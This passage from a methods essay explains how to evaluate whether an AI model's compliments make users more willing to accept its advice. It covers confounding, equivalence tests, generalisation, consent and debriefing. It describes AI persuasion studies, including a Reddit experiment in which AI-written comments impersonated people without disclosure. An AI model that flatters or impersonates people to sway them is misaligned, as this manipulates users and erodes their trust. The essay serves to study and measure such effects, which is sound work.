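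The table above shows what can go wrong if we replace "long chat" with "high trust". The curious people would have trusted the assistant anyway, and would have moved further for reasons unrelated to trust. We would attribute the entire 3-point effect to trust, even if trust did nothing. Simonsohn (2022), in *Mediation Analysis is Counterintuitively Invalid*, gives the example of two students who studied for the same number of hours, only one of whom had weekly quizzes. The student who studied that much without quizzes probably likes mathematics more, so comparing students with equal hours underestimates the benefit of quizzes and overestimates the benefit of studying. Randomly assigning the quizzes doesn't prevent this, because the hours were not randomly assigned.

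The order of the questions is another problem because people who have just accepted a recommendation may decide that its source is trustworthy. Yazan and colleagues found that people who rated their assistant as more competent had lost more confidence in the experts, while those who felt more emotional trust had lost less. They measured trust after the decision and acknowledge that these associations do not establish trust as the mechanism.

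Asking about trust before the final preference would fix the order but not the confounding. Bullock and Green (2021), in *The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative*, recommend relying on experimental design instead. The evaluator could randomly assign several compliments that raise trust by different amounts, and check whether persuasion rises with trust. This works only if the compliments don't differ in some other way that persuades.

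#### Reading a null result as no effect

Suppose the evaluation had 1,400 people and estimated the cue effect at 1 point, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to 3.1. The result is not significant, but the interval includes the 3-point effect the study was supposed to detect, so the study has not ruled that effect out. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* notes that researchers still routinely summarise non-significant findings as "no effect".

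To claim that praise makes no practical difference, the evaluator needs an equivalence test. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes a version that starts with the smallest effect of interest, say 2 points. Two one-sided tests then check whether the true effect is reliably above −2 and reliably below +2. At the usual 5% level for each test, both pass if the 90% interval fits between those bounds. Here the interval runs from −0.8 to 2.8, so the study hasn't shown that praise has an effect or that its effect is too small to matter. If praise had no effect, the evaluator would need about 3,400 people for an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test.

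The conclusion depends on the bounds, which set how large an effect can be and still count as negligible. Before collecting data, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr set bounds of 3.7 points for the effect of their AI label. That is nearly 30% of the shift their chatbot produced, which seems generous. Their data were precise enough to support bounds of about 2.1 points, which is much more persuasive. An evaluator should publish the bounds in advance and justify them, for example by estimating how many people would choose a different routine after a 2-point shift.

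#### Generalising from one topic, country or model

Recruiting more people reduces uncertainty about these two routines, but not about other advice. Suppose the true cue effect varies between topics with a standard deviation of 2 points around an average of 3. For most topics, the effect would then be between −1 and 7 points, and even a study of a million people discussing bedtime routines would measure it only for that topic. With 60 topics drawn at random, the variation between them would add a standard error of only about 0.3 points to the estimated average.

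Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used 60 policy issues, but they picked ones on which an earlier chatbot had been especially persuasive. Their findings therefore apply to issues on which people are fairly open to persuasion. Results can also depend on the country. Akbulut and colleagues got different results in India than in Britain and America.

The evaluator wrote all the messages herself, so the experiment tests her compliment. To apply the result to the company's model, she needs a transcript audit showing that the model's compliments resemble hers in wording, timing and frequency. She has to repeat the audit whenever the company updates the model.

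### Consent and correction

The evaluation involves influencing people in ways they may not notice, so it needs their consent. In 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to write comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, without telling the users or moderators. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that their accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The university formally warned the lead researcher, although it considered the risks minimal and the insights important. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the university said that its ethics committee had recommended changes to the experiment, but that the committee's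 decisions were not legally binding. The researchers later decided not to publish.

They had argued that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. That may be true of a study in that forum, but many experiments have measured AI persuasion in people who agreed to take part. The consent form for the sleep study can state that the assistant may argue for one option, that it may not give a balanced view, and that the researchers will explain the rest afterwards, without mentioning praise. This warning may reduce the effects by making everyone more sceptical, but it doesn't bias the comparisons between the eight groups, because they all read the same form.

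Debriefing has to do more than reveal the design. *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments* (Clayton, Porter and colleagues, 2024) reports that misinformation about COVID-19 raised vaccine hesitancy by 14.3 percentage points. Among people who received a standard debriefing before answering, hesitancy was still 8.4 points higher than among people who had seen no misinformation. The debriefing clearly did not undo the harm, and the 5.9-point difference was too imprecise to tell whether it helped at all.

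Clayton and colleagues had more success when they gave a detailed correction straight after the outcome questions and then had people tick a box to affirm that the content was false. This improved accuracy by more than two points on a seven-point scale. But people who have just ticked the box may repeat the correct answer without believing it, and the study did not test whether the improvement lasted. *Debriefing works* found that a week after a detailed debriefing, people believed invented news stories less than they had at first, and found the debunked stories less believable than new ones.

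Real persuasion studies vary in how much they tell participants afterwards. Akbulut and colleagues debriefed participants with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz. Yazan and colleagues did not debrief participants and never disclosed that they had instructed the assistant to argue against the experts. They judged the risk low because participants knew from the start that the city and its flood barrier were fictional.

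The sleep study needs a fuller debriefing than that, because its participants may follow the advice. Neither routine leaves anyone worse off, but the strong arguments covered the advantages of only one, so people leave with a one-sided view. The evaluator should explain the advantages of the other routine, tell people that the assistant picked its recommendation at random, and let them change their choice. She can then ask for their preference again. If people who heard the case for stretching still favour it more than people who heard the case for breathing do, the debriefing hasn't worked, and she should improve it before recruiting anyone else.

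### The verdict, and what other results would mean

With 12,500 people, the 95% intervals would be 2 to 4 points for the cue effect with full attention, 4 to 6 points with divided attention, and 0.6 to 3.4 points for the increase between the two. The evaluator could report that one compliment made people somewhat more willing to accept advice about a bedtime routine, that this effect required little attention, and that the compliment did not make people worse at telling good arguments from bad. These results would not establish that the response was involuntary. The company should expect the compliment to help a poor recommendation as much as a good one.

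Other results would support other conclusions, and each would leave at least one rival explanation for a further experiment to test.

| Result | Conclusion it supports | Rival explanation still standing |
|---|---|---|
| Distraction shrinks the argument effect but not the cue effect | Responding to praise takes little attention | The compliment was shorter and simpler than the arguments |
| Distraction shrinks the cue effect | People think about the praise before it affects them | Distracted people didn't notice the praise |
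| Strong and weak arguments persuade equally, even with full attention | People are not responding to the quality of the reasons | People lacked the knowledge to see which arguments were weak |
| Praise narrows the gap between strong and weak arguments | Praise makes people less discriminating | Strong arguments had already moved people as far as they would go |
| Praise reduces the shift | Praise backfires | This particular compliment sounded insincere |
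| The cue effect passes an equivalence test | This compliment makes no practical difference to this choice | It helps with some people and backfires with others |
| The cue effect is not significant and fails the equivalence test | None | Praise may have no effect, or one large enough to matter |
| Praise changes choices but not ratings | Praise affects what people do without changing their opinion | The ratings were too imprecise to register a small change of opinion |
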